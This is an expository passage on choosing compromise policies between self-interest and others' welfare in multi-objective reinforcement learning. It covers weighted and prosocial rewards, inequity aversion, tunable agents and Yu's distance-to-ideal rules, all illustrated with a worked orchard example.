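# Compromise policies between self-interest and cooperation in multi-objective reinforcement learning

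## Own reward and other people's welfare as a vector

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. The reward is usually a single number. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, it is a list of numbers, one for each objective, such as the power a wind turbine produces and the wear on its parts. The numbers can also represent what different people receive, with one for the agent or its owner and another for somebody else. The available ways of behaving then range from pure selfishness to self-sacrifice. A compromise policy is a way of behaving chosen from this range by a stated rule. Researchers have proposed several rules, including putting a fixed weight on the other party's reward, minimizing the distance to the best that each party could hope for, and applying a welfare function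 to what each party receives. The rules differ in many ways, but they all start from the same model of decisions over time.

### Decisions over time

That model is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. For example, if an agent picks fruit in an orchard, the state is the agent's position and which trees bear fruit, the actions are its moves, and each fruit it picks earns a reward of 1. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action, which is what "Markov" means here.

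The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a fruit picked ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a fruit picked now. A policy assigns each state an action or, if randomised, a probability for each action. Its value is its average return.

With a single reward, any two policies can be ranked by their value from a given starting state, and a standard theorem guarantees that at least one optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Neither property is guaranteed when the reward is a vector.

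### What a second entry changes

In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) define the multi-objective problem by changing only the reward function, which returns a list of numbers instead of a single number. The value of a policy is then also a list, called its value vector, with one expected return per objective.

Unlike single numbers, vectors cannot always be ranked. If one policy yields (5, 3) and another yields (4, 2), the first is better regardless of priorities. It Pareto-dominates the second, meaning that it is at least as good in every entry and strictly better in at least one. Neither (5, 3) nor (4, 6) dominates the other. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the Pareto-optimal policies together form the Pareto front. Discarding dominated policies often still leaves many to choose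 from. Perny and Weng (2010), in *On Finding Compromise Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, note that in some problems the number of Pareto-optimal deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Pareto optimality also does not ensure fairness, since a policy that gives one party nearly everything can be Pareto-optimal.

The same mathematics applies whatever the entries of the vector mean. In *On Minimizing Ordered Weighted Regrets in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, Ogryczak, Perny and Weng (2011) let them stand either for separate goals or for the individual payoffs of several agents. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) identify the case with exactly one entry per agent as a way to model degrees of altruism. In the mildest degree, agents agree to rule out dominated policies, so they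 help each other whenever doing so does not reduce their own payoff.

The second entry can also represent fairness rather than another party's payoff. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) studies the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. Its learners keep one table of estimates for material payoff and another for a moral incentive to be fair, and they combine the two using an adjustable coefficient before each choice. They behave markedly more fairly than learners that track payoff alone. This differs slightly from including the other party's payoff, because an agent can care about a fair split without caring how well the other side does.

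Some researchers doubt that the vector is necessary. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of one reward signal captures everything we mean by goals. If so, a designer could merge the entries at the start and use ordinary methods. Roijers and colleagues accept that someone must eventually reduce the vector to a choice, but they argue that merging early takes two steps, either of which can fail. First, the designer needs a scalarisation, a function that turns the value vector into one number, and may not know it when learning begins. A committee whose members disagree may never write one down, even if it could choose between concrete options. Second, the merged problem must still have rewards that add up over time, because the standard algorithms depend on it, and many scalarisations do not preserve this property.

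Hayes and colleagues also object that an engineer who adjusts a single reward until the behaviour looks acceptable is guessing at trade-offs that somebody else should make. This objection is stronger when the vector's entries are different people's welfare, because the engineer is then deciding who gets what.

### Three policies for two parties

Suppose an agent and its neighbour live off the same orchard. The first entry of the value vector is the agent's return and the second is the neighbour's. The agent has three deterministic policies worth considering (the numbers are invented). Under policy A, the selfish one, the agent strips every tree it can reach, which yields (10, 2). Under policy B, the sharing one, it leaves some trees alone, which yields (6, 4). Under policy C, the self-sacrificing one, it spends most of its time working for the neighbour, which yields (2, 8). None of the three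 dominates another. Moving from A to B lowers the agent's return by 4 and raises the neighbour's by 2, while moving from B to C lowers the agent's return by 4 and raises the neighbour's by 4.

Measuring how much each party gives up requires knowing the best value it could get. The ideal vector lists these values. Perny and Weng compute it by solving a separate single-reward problem for each party, ignoring the others. In the orchard, the first run finds A, with 10 for the agent, and the second finds C, with 8 for the neighbour, so the ideal vector is (10, 8). No policy achieves it, because the parties' interests conflict. A learner that does not yet know the problem cannot know the ideal vector either. *Enhanced Ideal Objective Vector Estimation for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) describes the typical stopgap in the neighbouring field of evolutionary search, which is to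 use the best value found so far for each entry.

The nadir is the worst value each party gets under any Pareto-optimal policy. Other policies are excluded because their returns don't show what either party risks in a sensible compromise. Burning down the orchard, for example, would leave both with nothing. Perny and Weng approximate the nadir from the single-party solutions they have already computed, taking the lowest return each party gets under any of them. A gives the neighbour 2 and C gives the agent 2, so the nadir estimate is (2, 2). *ParetoChat* (2026) describes the ideal and the true nadir as opposite corners of a box that contains every Pareto-optimal value vector. In this example, the agent's returns range over 8 units and the neighbour's over 6, so a loss of 4 is half of what the agent has at stake and two thirds of what the neighbour has.

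With two parties, this shortcut gives the exact nadir if ties are broken in the other party's favour (among policies equally good for the agent, the one best for the neighbour is chosen). With three or more parties, it can be wrong. *Nadir Values* (Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl, 2000) gives an example from a small network problem with three costs to minimise, so the nadir holds the highest costs. The true nadir is (11, 8, 7), but the shortcut produces (11, 7, 7) or (7, 7, 7), depending on which of two equally good solutions the solver returns for the second cost. Both results understate the worst case. In other problems the shortcut can overstate it, and the error can be arbitrarily large, which is why the result is called a "nadir estimate".

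Each party's regret is its ideal value minus the value the chosen policy gives it. Ogryczak and colleagues describe regret as an opportunity loss relative to the optimal expected reward.

| Policy | Own return | Neighbour's return | Own regret | Neighbour's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (selfish) | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| B (sharing) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C (self-sacrificing) | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

*Robust Min-Max (Regret) Optimization using Ordered Weighted Averaging* (2023) uses "regret" in an older sense associated with Savage. A decision-maker who does not know which scenario will occur compares the outcome in each scenario with the best possible outcome in that scenario. The arithmetic is the same, with scenarios in place of parties.

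Learning regret, by contrast, is the total reward a learner loses during training compared with the policy it should have followed. Suppose the agent should follow A but earns only 4 per season for fifty seasons before it learns how to earn 10. Its learning regret reaches 50 × 6 = 300 and then stops growing. Better training can reduce this regret, but the neighbour's regret under A is 6 in every season, however well the agent has learned A.

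### Tossing a coin between policies

The agent has many more than three options if it can choose between policies at random. If it tosses a fair coin at the start of each season and follows A on heads and C on tails, its own expected return is ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6, and the neighbour's is ½ × 2 + ½ × 8 = 5. The value vector is (6, 5), with regrets of (4, 3), and it dominates B's (6, 4). Choosing A with any probability between one half and two thirds, and C otherwise, also dominates B.

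Roijers and colleagues state the general principle that a policy that chooses among other policies at random has a value vector equal to the weighted average of theirs. The agent should make this choice at the start of an episode (one complete run of the task). Rădulescu and colleagues relay a warning that switching policies mid-episode is likely to produce erratic and inferior behaviour. For example, an agent that switches halfway through a season could waste the work it has already done for its neighbour.

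A fixed schedule can sometimes replace the coin. Roijers and colleagues give an example with a single state and three actions, which pay (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). When γ is above 0.5, alternating between the first two actions dominates the apparent compromise of always taking the third. No policy that repeats a single action dominates that compromise. With a lower γ, the party who goes second discounts its turns so heavily that it would do better under the third action.

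B is Pareto-optimal if the agent must pick one deterministic policy and stay with it, but not if it may choose between policies at random. The ideal vector and the nadir estimate are the same in both cases, because A and C still determine them. There can be good reasons to avoid randomizing. Roijers and colleagues mention medical treatment, where choosing a patient's therapy by chance may be inappropriate. Also, (6, 5) is only an average, and in any one season the parties get (10, 2) or (2, 8). Somebody who cares about each season separately may not regard this as a compromise.

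### Who controls whom

The neighbour has been passive so far, but real neighbours act. A Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, models several agents. Each agent has its own actions and its own reward function, and the next state and everyone's rewards depend on what all the agents do. If each agent's reward is a vector, the game is a multi-objective stochastic game. People speak of "the" Pareto-optimal policies of such a game in at least three situations, and the same value vectors mean something different in each.

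A planner may control everyone. Rădulescu and colleagues point out that a team with fully shared interests reduces to a single agent that chooses from all combinations of the members' actions, and a planner who has settled on one rule for weighing the parties is in the same position. This becomes difficult with many agents, since ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions. For a planner, A, B and C are joint policies that specify what both the agent and the neighbour do, and both will follow the one the planner picks.

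Alternatively, one agent chooses its policy while the others' policies stay fixed. The others then become part of the environment, and the game reduces to a Markov decision process with a vector reward. A, B and C are now policies of that agent alone, and their value vectors depend on how the neighbour behaves. The ideal vector can also change, but none of its components can exceed the planner's, because the planner could have chosen the same behaviour for the neighbour.

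When several agents learn at once, a policy's value vector depends on what the other agents learn. C might yield (2, 8) while a neighbour keeps working, but something worse for both once the neighbour learns that fruit arrives without effort. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) points to work in which an agent models how its current actions can change its partner's future policy. Rădulescu and colleagues warn that agents with separate goals may keep reacting to one another and never reach stable policies.

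Even when such agents settle, they may settle on a poor outcome. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, though all would do better by cooperating. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* illustrates this with the best-known case, the prisoner's dilemma. If two suspects both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Testifying saves a suspect one year whatever the other does, so two self-interested suspects end up with rewards of (−2, −2) when (−1, −1) was available. A planner would never pick (−2, −2), because it is Pareto-dominated, but it is a Nash equilibrium, since neither suspect gains by changing course alone.

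The formal definition uses four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the conditions. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P) and better than being exploited (R > S). There must also be a motive to defect, which is greed if T > R or fear if P > S; the prisoner's dilemma has both. Finally, R must exceed the average of S and T, which means the parties do better by cooperating than by tossing the coin from the orchard to decide who exploits whom. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, since cooperating gives one year in prison each and the coin gives an average of one and a half. A, B and C don't meet it, because there the coin is better than sharing. *Fairness over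 Equality* (2026) states the conditions separately for each agent, which allows for unequal stakes.

In Markov games, cooperating is generally not a single action, so *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) extends the definition of a social dilemma to whole policies. It sorts policies into a cooperative and a defecting set, for instance by setting thresholds on how aggressive they are, and tests whether their long-run returns satisfy the same inequalities from some starting state. DeepMind's example is the game Gathering, in which two agents collect apples and can each fire a beam that removes the other for a while. The agents learn to leave each other alone when apples are plentiful and to shoot each other as apples become scarce.

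## Putting a fixed weight on others' reward

The simplest way to choose among A, B and C is to decide once how much the neighbour counts. With a weight w between 0 and 1 on its own return, the agent picks the policy with the highest value of

w × own return + (1 − w) × neighbour's return.

Under this linear scalarisation, the agent ignores the neighbour's reward at w = 1, weights both rewards equally at w = ½, and pursues only the neighbour's reward at w = 0.

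The best argument for a fixed weight is that it turns the problem into a standard Markov decision process. Weighting the rewards at every step and then adding them up gives the same number as adding them up first and weighting the totals. Suppose the agent gets one fruit today and the neighbour gets one tomorrow, with w = ½ and γ = 0.9. Weighting first gives ½ + 0.9 × ½ = 0.95. Adding up first gives returns of 1 and 0.9, and half of each again makes 0.95. A designer can therefore mix the two rewards into one number at each step and use any standard algorithm, and a deterministic optimal policy is again guaranteed. Roijers and colleagues worry that merged rewards may no longer add up, but this problem doesn't arise with a weighted sum. Merging the rewards step by step does restrict the designer to a linear function, as Källström and Heintz note in *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation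 using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

If both weights are positive, a policy that maximizes the weighted sum of rewards is Pareto-optimal, because any policy that gave one party more reward and the other no less would have a higher sum.

Finally, the weight is easy to interpret. At w = 0.75, the agent gives up one unit of its own return only if the neighbour gains more than three, assuming the two returns are in comparable units. Linear weights are widely used in the field, and *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives their interpretability and simple algorithms as reasons for using them.

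### The jump from C to A

In the orchard, the weighted sums are 2 + 8w for A, 4 + 2w for B and 8 − 6w for C. C has the highest sum when w is below 3/7 (about 0.43), and A has the highest when w is above it. At 3/7, A and C tie at about 5.43, and B's sum is about 4.86. B beats A only if w is below 1/3 and beats C only if w is above 1/2, so no weight makes B the best choice. Moving w from 0.42 to 0.43 switches the best choice from C to A, which cuts the neighbour's return from 8 to 2 without passing through any intermediate value.

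The reason is visible in a plot of the three value vectors, with the agent's return on one axis and the neighbour's on the other. Each weight sets the slope of a straight line, and maximising the weighted sum means sliding that line outwards until it touches the last available point. B lies on the inner side of the segment from A to C, in a concave, or non-convex, region of the Pareto front, so the last point is always A or C. This limitation depends on the shape of the front. If sharing yielded (7, 6) instead of (6, 4), it would have the highest weighted sum for every w between 2/7 and 4/7.

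If the agent may randomise, nobody should want B, because tossing a fair coin between A and C gives (6, 5). But a fixed weight can't single out the fair coin. At w = 3/7, A, C and every mixture of the two have the same weighted sum, so the rule doesn't rank the coin above pure selfishness. At any other weight, either A or C alone has the highest weighted sum. A designer who wants (6, 5) therefore has to specify it in some other way.

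"Equal concern" also protects the neighbour less than the name suggests. At w = ½ the agent maximises the total, which is 12 under A and 10 under each of the others, so it chooses A, strips every tree and leaves the neighbour with 2.

### Other-regarding rewards

Much of the work on cooperation between learning agents uses this rule or a close variant, usually called a social preference. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) gives three common versions in the same notation.

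The plainest is the prosocial reward, which adds the others' average reward, times some coefficient α, to the agent's own. A variant used by Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, is

(1 − λ) × own reward + λ × social welfare,

where social welfare is typically the sum of everybody's rewards. The agent's own reward is part of that sum, so with two parties the formula simplifies to own + λ × other's. An agent with λ = 1, which Ivanov and colleagues call fully social, weights both parties equally. It corresponds to w = ½ and not to w = 0.

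Social value orientation comes from psychology, where researchers measure it as an angle. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) describes the standard test. A participant makes six choices, each among nine ways of dividing resources with another person, and the angle is

arctan((average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50)).

People with angles above 57.15° count as altruists, those between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualists, and those below −12.04° as competitive. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) applies the same scale to language models by giving each model an angle and a description of what it means. The models played a trading game in which their shared port could collapse. Models with selfish angles were far more likely than those with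 prosocial angles to ask for more than they offered.

For a learning agent with angle φ, the reward becomes cos φ × own + sin φ × the others' average. This again puts a fixed weight on the agent's own reward, w = 1/(1 + tan φ) for angles from 0° to 90°. If a measured angle carried over directly to rewards, the prosocial band would cover weights from about 0.71 down to 0.39. The orchard's switch from A to C comes at about 53°, near the high-angle end of that band, so most agents with prosocial angles would still choose A. Competitive angles correspond to a negative weight on the other party, which the formula with w between 0 and 1 cannot express.

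Inequity aversion penalises differences. With two parties, the agent maximises

own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0).

The α term penalizes being behind, and the β term penalizes being ahead. When the agent is ahead, the formula equals (1 − β) × own + β × other, an ordinary weighted sum. When it is behind, the formula equals (1 + α) × own − α × other, so the other party's gains lower the policy's score. The weight on the other party's return depends on who is ahead, and this is enough for the formula to select the sharing policy. For the orchard's returns, the formula gives 10 − 8β for A, 6 − 2β for B and 2 − 6α for C, so B scores highest once β exceeds 2/3.

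| Rule for two parties | Choice in the orchard (deterministic policies) |
|---|---|
| w × own + (1 − w) × other | C below w = 3/7, A above |
| own + α × other | A below α = 4/3, C above |
| cos φ × own + sin φ × other | A below about 53°, C above |
| own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0) | A below β = 2/3, B above (for β up to 1) |

Inequity aversion loses a convenience of the fixed weight, which can be applied to each step's reward separately. If the agent eats a fruit today and the neighbour eats one tomorrow, comparing their rewards at each step shows inequality on both days, although the totals are equal. Mohamed and colleagues follow earlier work in comparing discounted running totals instead of single rewards.

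Concern for the other party and concern for equality can also go into one formula. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use

(α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ).

At ρ = 1 this is the weighted sum, and lower values of ρ put more emphasis on equality. They apply it to returns from the present onwards, so that an agent isn't judged only by the reward it has already collected. In two simulated dilemmas, one about cleaning a shared river and one about overharvesting apples, their agents earned more total reward and divided it more evenly than selfish or inequity-averse learners. The altruistic part mainly encouraged agents to contribute, and the fairness part made the contributions mutual.

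### Tunable agents

The designer may not know the right weight before training, and that weight can change if other agents start to behave differently. Training a new agent for each weight would be slow. Källström and Heintz proposed in 2019 to train one agent for a range of weights, so that users could adjust the weight afterwards.

O'Callaghan and Mannion later spelled out the procedure for a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each possible action. It runs as follows:

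1. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a set of weights at random from an allowed range.
2. At every step, the network receives the state together with the weights and estimates how good each action is under those weights. The agent usually takes the best one and occasionally explores.
3. The environment returns a vector of rewards, and the agent multiplies it by the weights to get one number.
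4. The agent stores the state, the action, that number, the next state and the weights in its replay memory, a store of past experience.
5. After the episode, the network trains on a random batch from the memory.

The memory has to store the weights because the same event can be worth a lot under one set of weights and nothing under another. After training, a user can change the agent's behaviour by entering different weights, without changing the network.

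Källström and Heintz tried this on an 8×8 grid containing green, red and yellow items, where a second, scripted agent pursued only the red ones. The tunable agent had a weight for each colour and another for items the scripted agent collected, all between −20 and +20. With −20 on the scripted agent's items, the tunable agent went after the red ones and sometimes chased the scripted agent so long that it ran out of time to collect the rest. In the "generous" setting, with +20 on the scripted agent's items and 0 on red ones, it rarely collected a red item. This setup is similar to the orchard because one weight directly controls how much another party's success is worth.

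### The Wolfpack study

In *Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, O'Callaghan and Mannion (2021) extended the method to two agents learning at once. They used a simplified version of the game Wolfpack, in which two predators hunted one randomly moving prey on a 16×16 grid with obstacles. A capture counted as a team capture if the second predator was within three steps of the prey, and as a lone capture otherwise. Each episode ended with a capture or after 150 steps.

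Each predator received four reward signals: −1 for every step, −1 for hitting a wall, +1 for a lone capture and +1 for a team capture. O'Callaghan and Mannion fixed the weights on the step and wall penalties at 0.005 and 0.025, which left 0.97 to divide between the two kinds of capture. In each of 80,000 training episodes, each predator separately drew its lone-capture weight from five evenly spaced values between 0 and 0.97, and the rest went to team captures.

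The predators then played 250 test episodes with each combination of weights. The more weight they had on team captures, the more often they hunted together. With a high weight on team captures, they typically met first and then approached the prey from different sides, whereas with a high weight on lone captures, each rushed at it alone. The pattern held for weights between the five training values and for pairs with different weights. It even held when a third predator joined, although neither network had been trained on images with two partners.

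The tunable predators captured slightly less prey than predators trained for a single weight setting. A first comparison had suggested the opposite because of a failure among the predators trained for a single setting. Two copies of the same cooperative network often ended up on the same square, where each could see only one predator. They then took identical actions until the episode ended, apparently waiting for the other to arrive. Training the two with different random seeds fixed the problem.

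The study gives weaker evidence about social dilemmas than its title suggests. O'Callaghan and Mannion built a payoff matrix from games between fully cooperative and fully competitive predators, and found that cooperating gave the higher payoff whatever the other predator did. Neither greed nor fear was present, so the game was not a social dilemma by the conditions in the previous section. The payoffs also counted team captures for cooperative predators but lone captures for competitive ones. The weights applied to two ways a predator could earn its own reward, and none applied directly to its partner's reward. The experiment shows that one network can produce a range of cooperative behaviour on request, but not that a weight can sustain cooperation when agents gain by defecting. Whether it can also depends on the other agents' incentives.

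### Checking and learning the weights

De las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual measures can't tell whether such agents obey their weights. Hypervolume is the area (or volume) between the value vectors that an agent achieves and some poor reference point. Expected utility is the average, across weights, of the utility of the best vector achieved for each weight. An orchard agent could play C when its owner asks for selfishness and A when its owner asks for sacrifice. It would be doing the reverse of what its owner wants, but it would still get the top score on both measures because it achieves both vectors.

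They propose measuring controllability by rank correlation. An evaluator runs the agent under many weights, orders the runs by the weight on one party, and checks whether that party's returns follow the same order. The backwards orchard agent would get a negative score. O'Callaghan and Mannion had done more or less the same thing by eye when they plotted capture rates against weights.

Other recent methods let the agents set their own weights. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two self-driving cars at a junction without signals. If both put most of their weight on speed, they may collide, and if both put it on safety, they may both wait. It is better if one car leans towards yielding and the other towards passing. In their method, each agent has a planner that maps the agent's local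 observations to a probability distribution over weights. The agent draws weights from this distribution and acts on them. Training rewards the planner when the team does well, with a bonus for weights that differ between agents.

In a task where two agents had to cover two landmarks, this method succeeded every time, while the best of three standard methods that weighted all objectives equally succeeded 80% of the time. In a StarCraft battle with three units per side, it tied with the best of them at 97%. These results come from only three random seeds per task. Too large a diversity bonus also slowed learning, so different weights are useful only when they suit the task.

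*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) separates the team's weights from those of individual agents. A person sets fixed team weights for objectives such as finishing a task and saving energy. Each agent also has private weights that steer its learning. After an update, the agents gather new experience, and the algorithm scores it using the team's weights and adjusts each agent's private weights in the direction that would have improved the score.

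The version with private weights that vary with the situation had the highest average hypervolume on all four test tasks, but its margins over a simpler method without private weights were small. On one task the averages were 1,966 and 1,959, with standard deviations of about 25. The simpler method already estimated each agent's contribution to each objective, and that seems to explain most of the improvement over fully independent learners, which averaged 1,245.

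Both methods are for teams whose agents share a final goal, and the weights determine which agent does which part of the job. If the entries of the vector represented different people's welfare, someone outside the learning process would still have to choose the team's weights.

### Credit for other agents' rewards

Ivanov and colleagues raise a more practical objection to simple reward mixing, which is the credit assignment problem. An agent has to work out which changes in its mixed reward it caused. Suppose five agents harvest apples and each receives part of everybody's reward. One agent's reward may rise because a distant agent found a full tree, whatever the first agent was doing.

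They respond by keeping the weight but applying it later. Because the weighted sum is linear, an agent's mixed value is (1 − λ) times its selfish value plus λ times the social value. Separate components can therefore learn the two values, and the agent combines them when it decides how to act (or, in one version, when it updates its policy). The social component can use methods designed for teams, such as COMA. COMA credits each agent with the difference between the value of the team's actual actions and the average value across that agent's possible actions, with the other agents' actions held fixed.

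They first used a modified prisoner's dilemma to illustrate why the weight matters. Mutual defection gives each player 5 and mutual cooperation gives each 10, but the second player can also sacrifice itself, which leaves it with nothing and gives the first player 21. Simple learners both defected for λ up to 0.3 and both cooperated from 0.4 to 0.8. From 0.9 upwards, the second player sacrificed itself, although this raised the total only from 20 to 21.

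Two larger games gave mixed evidence on credit assignment. In Eldorado, two agents need food and water to survive and can rob each other. Selfish agents survived for an average of about 800 out of a possible 1,000 steps. Plain reward mixing did worse than selfishness because both agents shared the penalty for each death, but an agent that died first never experienced the penalty for the other's death, so each tried to die first. Combining estimated returns instead of rewards solved this. Even then, in one version of the method, fully social agents ended up with one agent collecting nearly everything, and λ = 0.5 worked best for both survival and fairness.

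In Harvest, five agents share apples that regrow only if enough remain nearby. Selfish agents collected about 200 apples per episode, agents with separate components collected more than 800, and agents using plain reward mixing collected even more. Ivanov and colleagues accept that the extra components can hurt performance. The credit problem is real, but in this five-agent game the simplest method beat the methods designed to solve it, based on three runs of each. As in the orchard, the largest total came with a very uneven division, in this case at the highest λ. In one version, lowering λ to 0.9 reduced the total slightly and made the division considerably fairer.

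### Rewards that nobody can see

To compute any of these rewards, an agent must know what rewards the others receive. In a simulation, it can read them directly. Outside simulations, people don't usually report how much they enjoy things, and Mohamed and colleagues point out that car makers have no reason to share their vehicles' objectives with competitors.

In one method, each agent estimates others' rewards from its own experience. The agent learns a model that predicts its own reward from its observations and actions. It then applies the model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate the reward it would have received in the other's place. This estimate replaces the other's true reward in an ordinary social preference, and can affect either the agent's reward or the size of its policy updates. The agents still see one another's observations and actions during training, so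 the method removes the need for only some of the information that earlier methods required.

Mohamed and colleagues tested it in three dilemmas, with eight runs per setting. In Escape Room, an agent that pulls a lever gets a reward of −1, and if at least half the agents pull it together, each agent waiting at the door gets 10. With five agents, the best possible total is 3 × (−1) + 2 × 10 = 17. Selfish learners never pulled the lever and earned nothing. The best self-referenced agents reached 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards. Agents with a social value orientation reached only about half that total when the weight on others' reward was too low to outweigh the −1 for pulling the lever.

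In Clean Up, apples grow only while somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. The most productive group combined the prosocial reward with true rewards and collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest member got nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. A group that used inequity aversion and estimated rewards collected about 12% less, but each of its five members did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. Agents in this group also judged one another partly by what they were likely to earn next. Without this forecast, an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner is about to have apples too. Agents stopped eating altogether when they had true rewards, no forecast and a strong penalty for being ahead.

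In Commons Harvest, where seven agents must leave enough apples to regrow, agents with true rewards collected the most apples, but most of the extra apples went to one agent. The best self-referenced agents still collected twice as much as selfish ones. Their reward estimates were poor in this game, partly because a rare penalty of 50 for being hit by a beam dominated what the model learned.

The method has clearer limits when agents see little or want different things. When each agent could see only the area around itself, adding inequity aversion to the reward stopped working because the forecasts showed inequality where there was none. Using the estimates in the policy updates still worked. In another test, two of the five Clean Up agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. The others could not detect this because they estimated the value of every apple from their own reward. Self-referenced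 agents still divided the returns more evenly than agents that saw the true rewards, but neither group divided the apples according to how much each agent valued them. If one agent's reward comes from events that mean nothing to another, such as finding a kind of fruit that only the first one eats, the second agent cannot estimate that reward from a model of its own.

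## Choosing the policy closest to the ideal vector

No fixed weight makes the sharing policy B the best choice in the orchard. Another approach is to choose the policy closest to the ideal vector, (10, 8). Yu (1973) proposed this for groups that must make a joint decision, in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*. Yu called the ideal vector the group's utopia point and a decision's distance from it the group regret.

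Which policy is closest depends on how one measures distance, and Yu allowed for a whole family of measures. Yu and Leitmann (1974), in *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution*, give the formula as

group regret = (r₁^p + r₂^p + … + rₙ^p)^(1/p),

where r₁ to rₙ are the regrets of the n parties and p is any number from 1 upwards. Mathematicians call this the L_p distance. At p = 1 it is the sum of the regrets, and at p = 2 it is the ordinary straight-line distance on a plot. As p grows, the largest regret counts for more and more, and in the limit (p = ∞) nothing else counts. That limit is the Chebyshev rule, which chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

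| Policy | Regrets | Group regret, p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (selfish) | (0, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B (sharing) | (4, 4) | 8 | 5.66 | 4 |
| C (self-sacrificing) | (8, 0) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Under A and C, one party has all the regret, so the group regret doesn't depend on p. B's group regret is 4 × 2^(1/p), which falls from 8 at p = 1 towards 4 as p grows. It equals A's group regret of 6 when p is about 1.71, so the rule selects A for smaller p and B for larger p. The Chebyshev rule, which is the limit as p grows, selects B because its largest individual regret is only 4.

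Setting p = 1 is equivalent to using the fixed weight w = ½, which also selected A. The ideal returns add up to 18, so the total regret is 18 minus the total return, and minimising the total regret maximises the total return.

### What the exponent does

Freimer and Yu (1976), in *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, interpret a small p as emphasising the group's total return and a larger p as giving more weight to individual regrets. Yu and Leitmann state that, for two parties, increasing p lowers both the total return and the largest regret.

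The result assumes a front without inward dents, which the orchard has only if the agent may randomise. The agent can then choose any mixture of A and C. At p = 1 it still chooses A, with a total return of 12 and a largest regret of 6. At p = 2 it follows A with probability 0.64, which gives expected returns of (7.12, 4.16), a total of 11.28 and a largest regret of 3.84. Under the Chebyshev rule, it follows A with probability 4/7, which gives a total return of about 11.14 and a regret of about 3.43 for each party. Both parties do better than under B, where each has a regret of 4.

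If only deterministic policies are allowed, the choice jumps from A to B at p ≈ 1.71. With randomisation, the choice moves smoothly along the segment from A towards C and stops where the regrets are equal.

This interpretation of p works well for two parties, but Freimer and Yu constructed an example to show that it almost never extends to three or more. In those cases, a designer can't assume that raising p will shift the choice steadily in one direction.

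Yu and Leitmann list other properties of these rules. Some are reassuring:

- For any finite p, the chosen policy is Pareto-optimal. A policy that gave one party more and nobody less would lower one regret without raising another, so it would be closer to the ideal.
- If the parties' positions are interchangeable and mixtures are available, everybody gets the same return (for p above 1).
- Removing options that the rule did not choose doesn't change its choice, provided the ideal vector stays the same.

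They also list "no dictatorship", meaning that no single party's return decides the outcome without the others being considered. This condition is weaker than its name suggests, because at p = 1 the rule includes the neighbour's regret and still selects A, which gives the agent its highest possible return.

Their paper also connects the rules to the control of systems that change over time, for which Salukvadze had independently proposed the case p = 2. In one of his problems, a controller pushes a moving point to a target and must trade early arrival against speed on arrival. The definition of group regret does not require a one-off decision, so the same distance applies to the value vectors of policies.

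Yu and Leitmann acknowledged weaknesses in this method. Adding or comparing regrets treats a unit of one party's loss as comparable to a unit of another's, which the parties may not accept. Measuring one party's return in different units can also change the choice, which Yu and Leitmann call a defect.

### When nobody knows the right weight

The best argument for the Chebyshev rule begins by accepting the fixed-weight view. Suppose there is a right weight w on the agent's own return, but the designer has no idea what it is. The loss from choosing a policy is the highest weighted sum that any policy achieves at w, minus the chosen policy's weighted sum at w. A cautious designer would choose the policy whose worst possible loss is smallest.

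| Policy | Loss if w = 0 | Loss if w = 3/7 | Loss if w = 1 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (selfish) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B (sharing) | 4 | 0.57 | 4 | 4 |
| C (self-sacrificing) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

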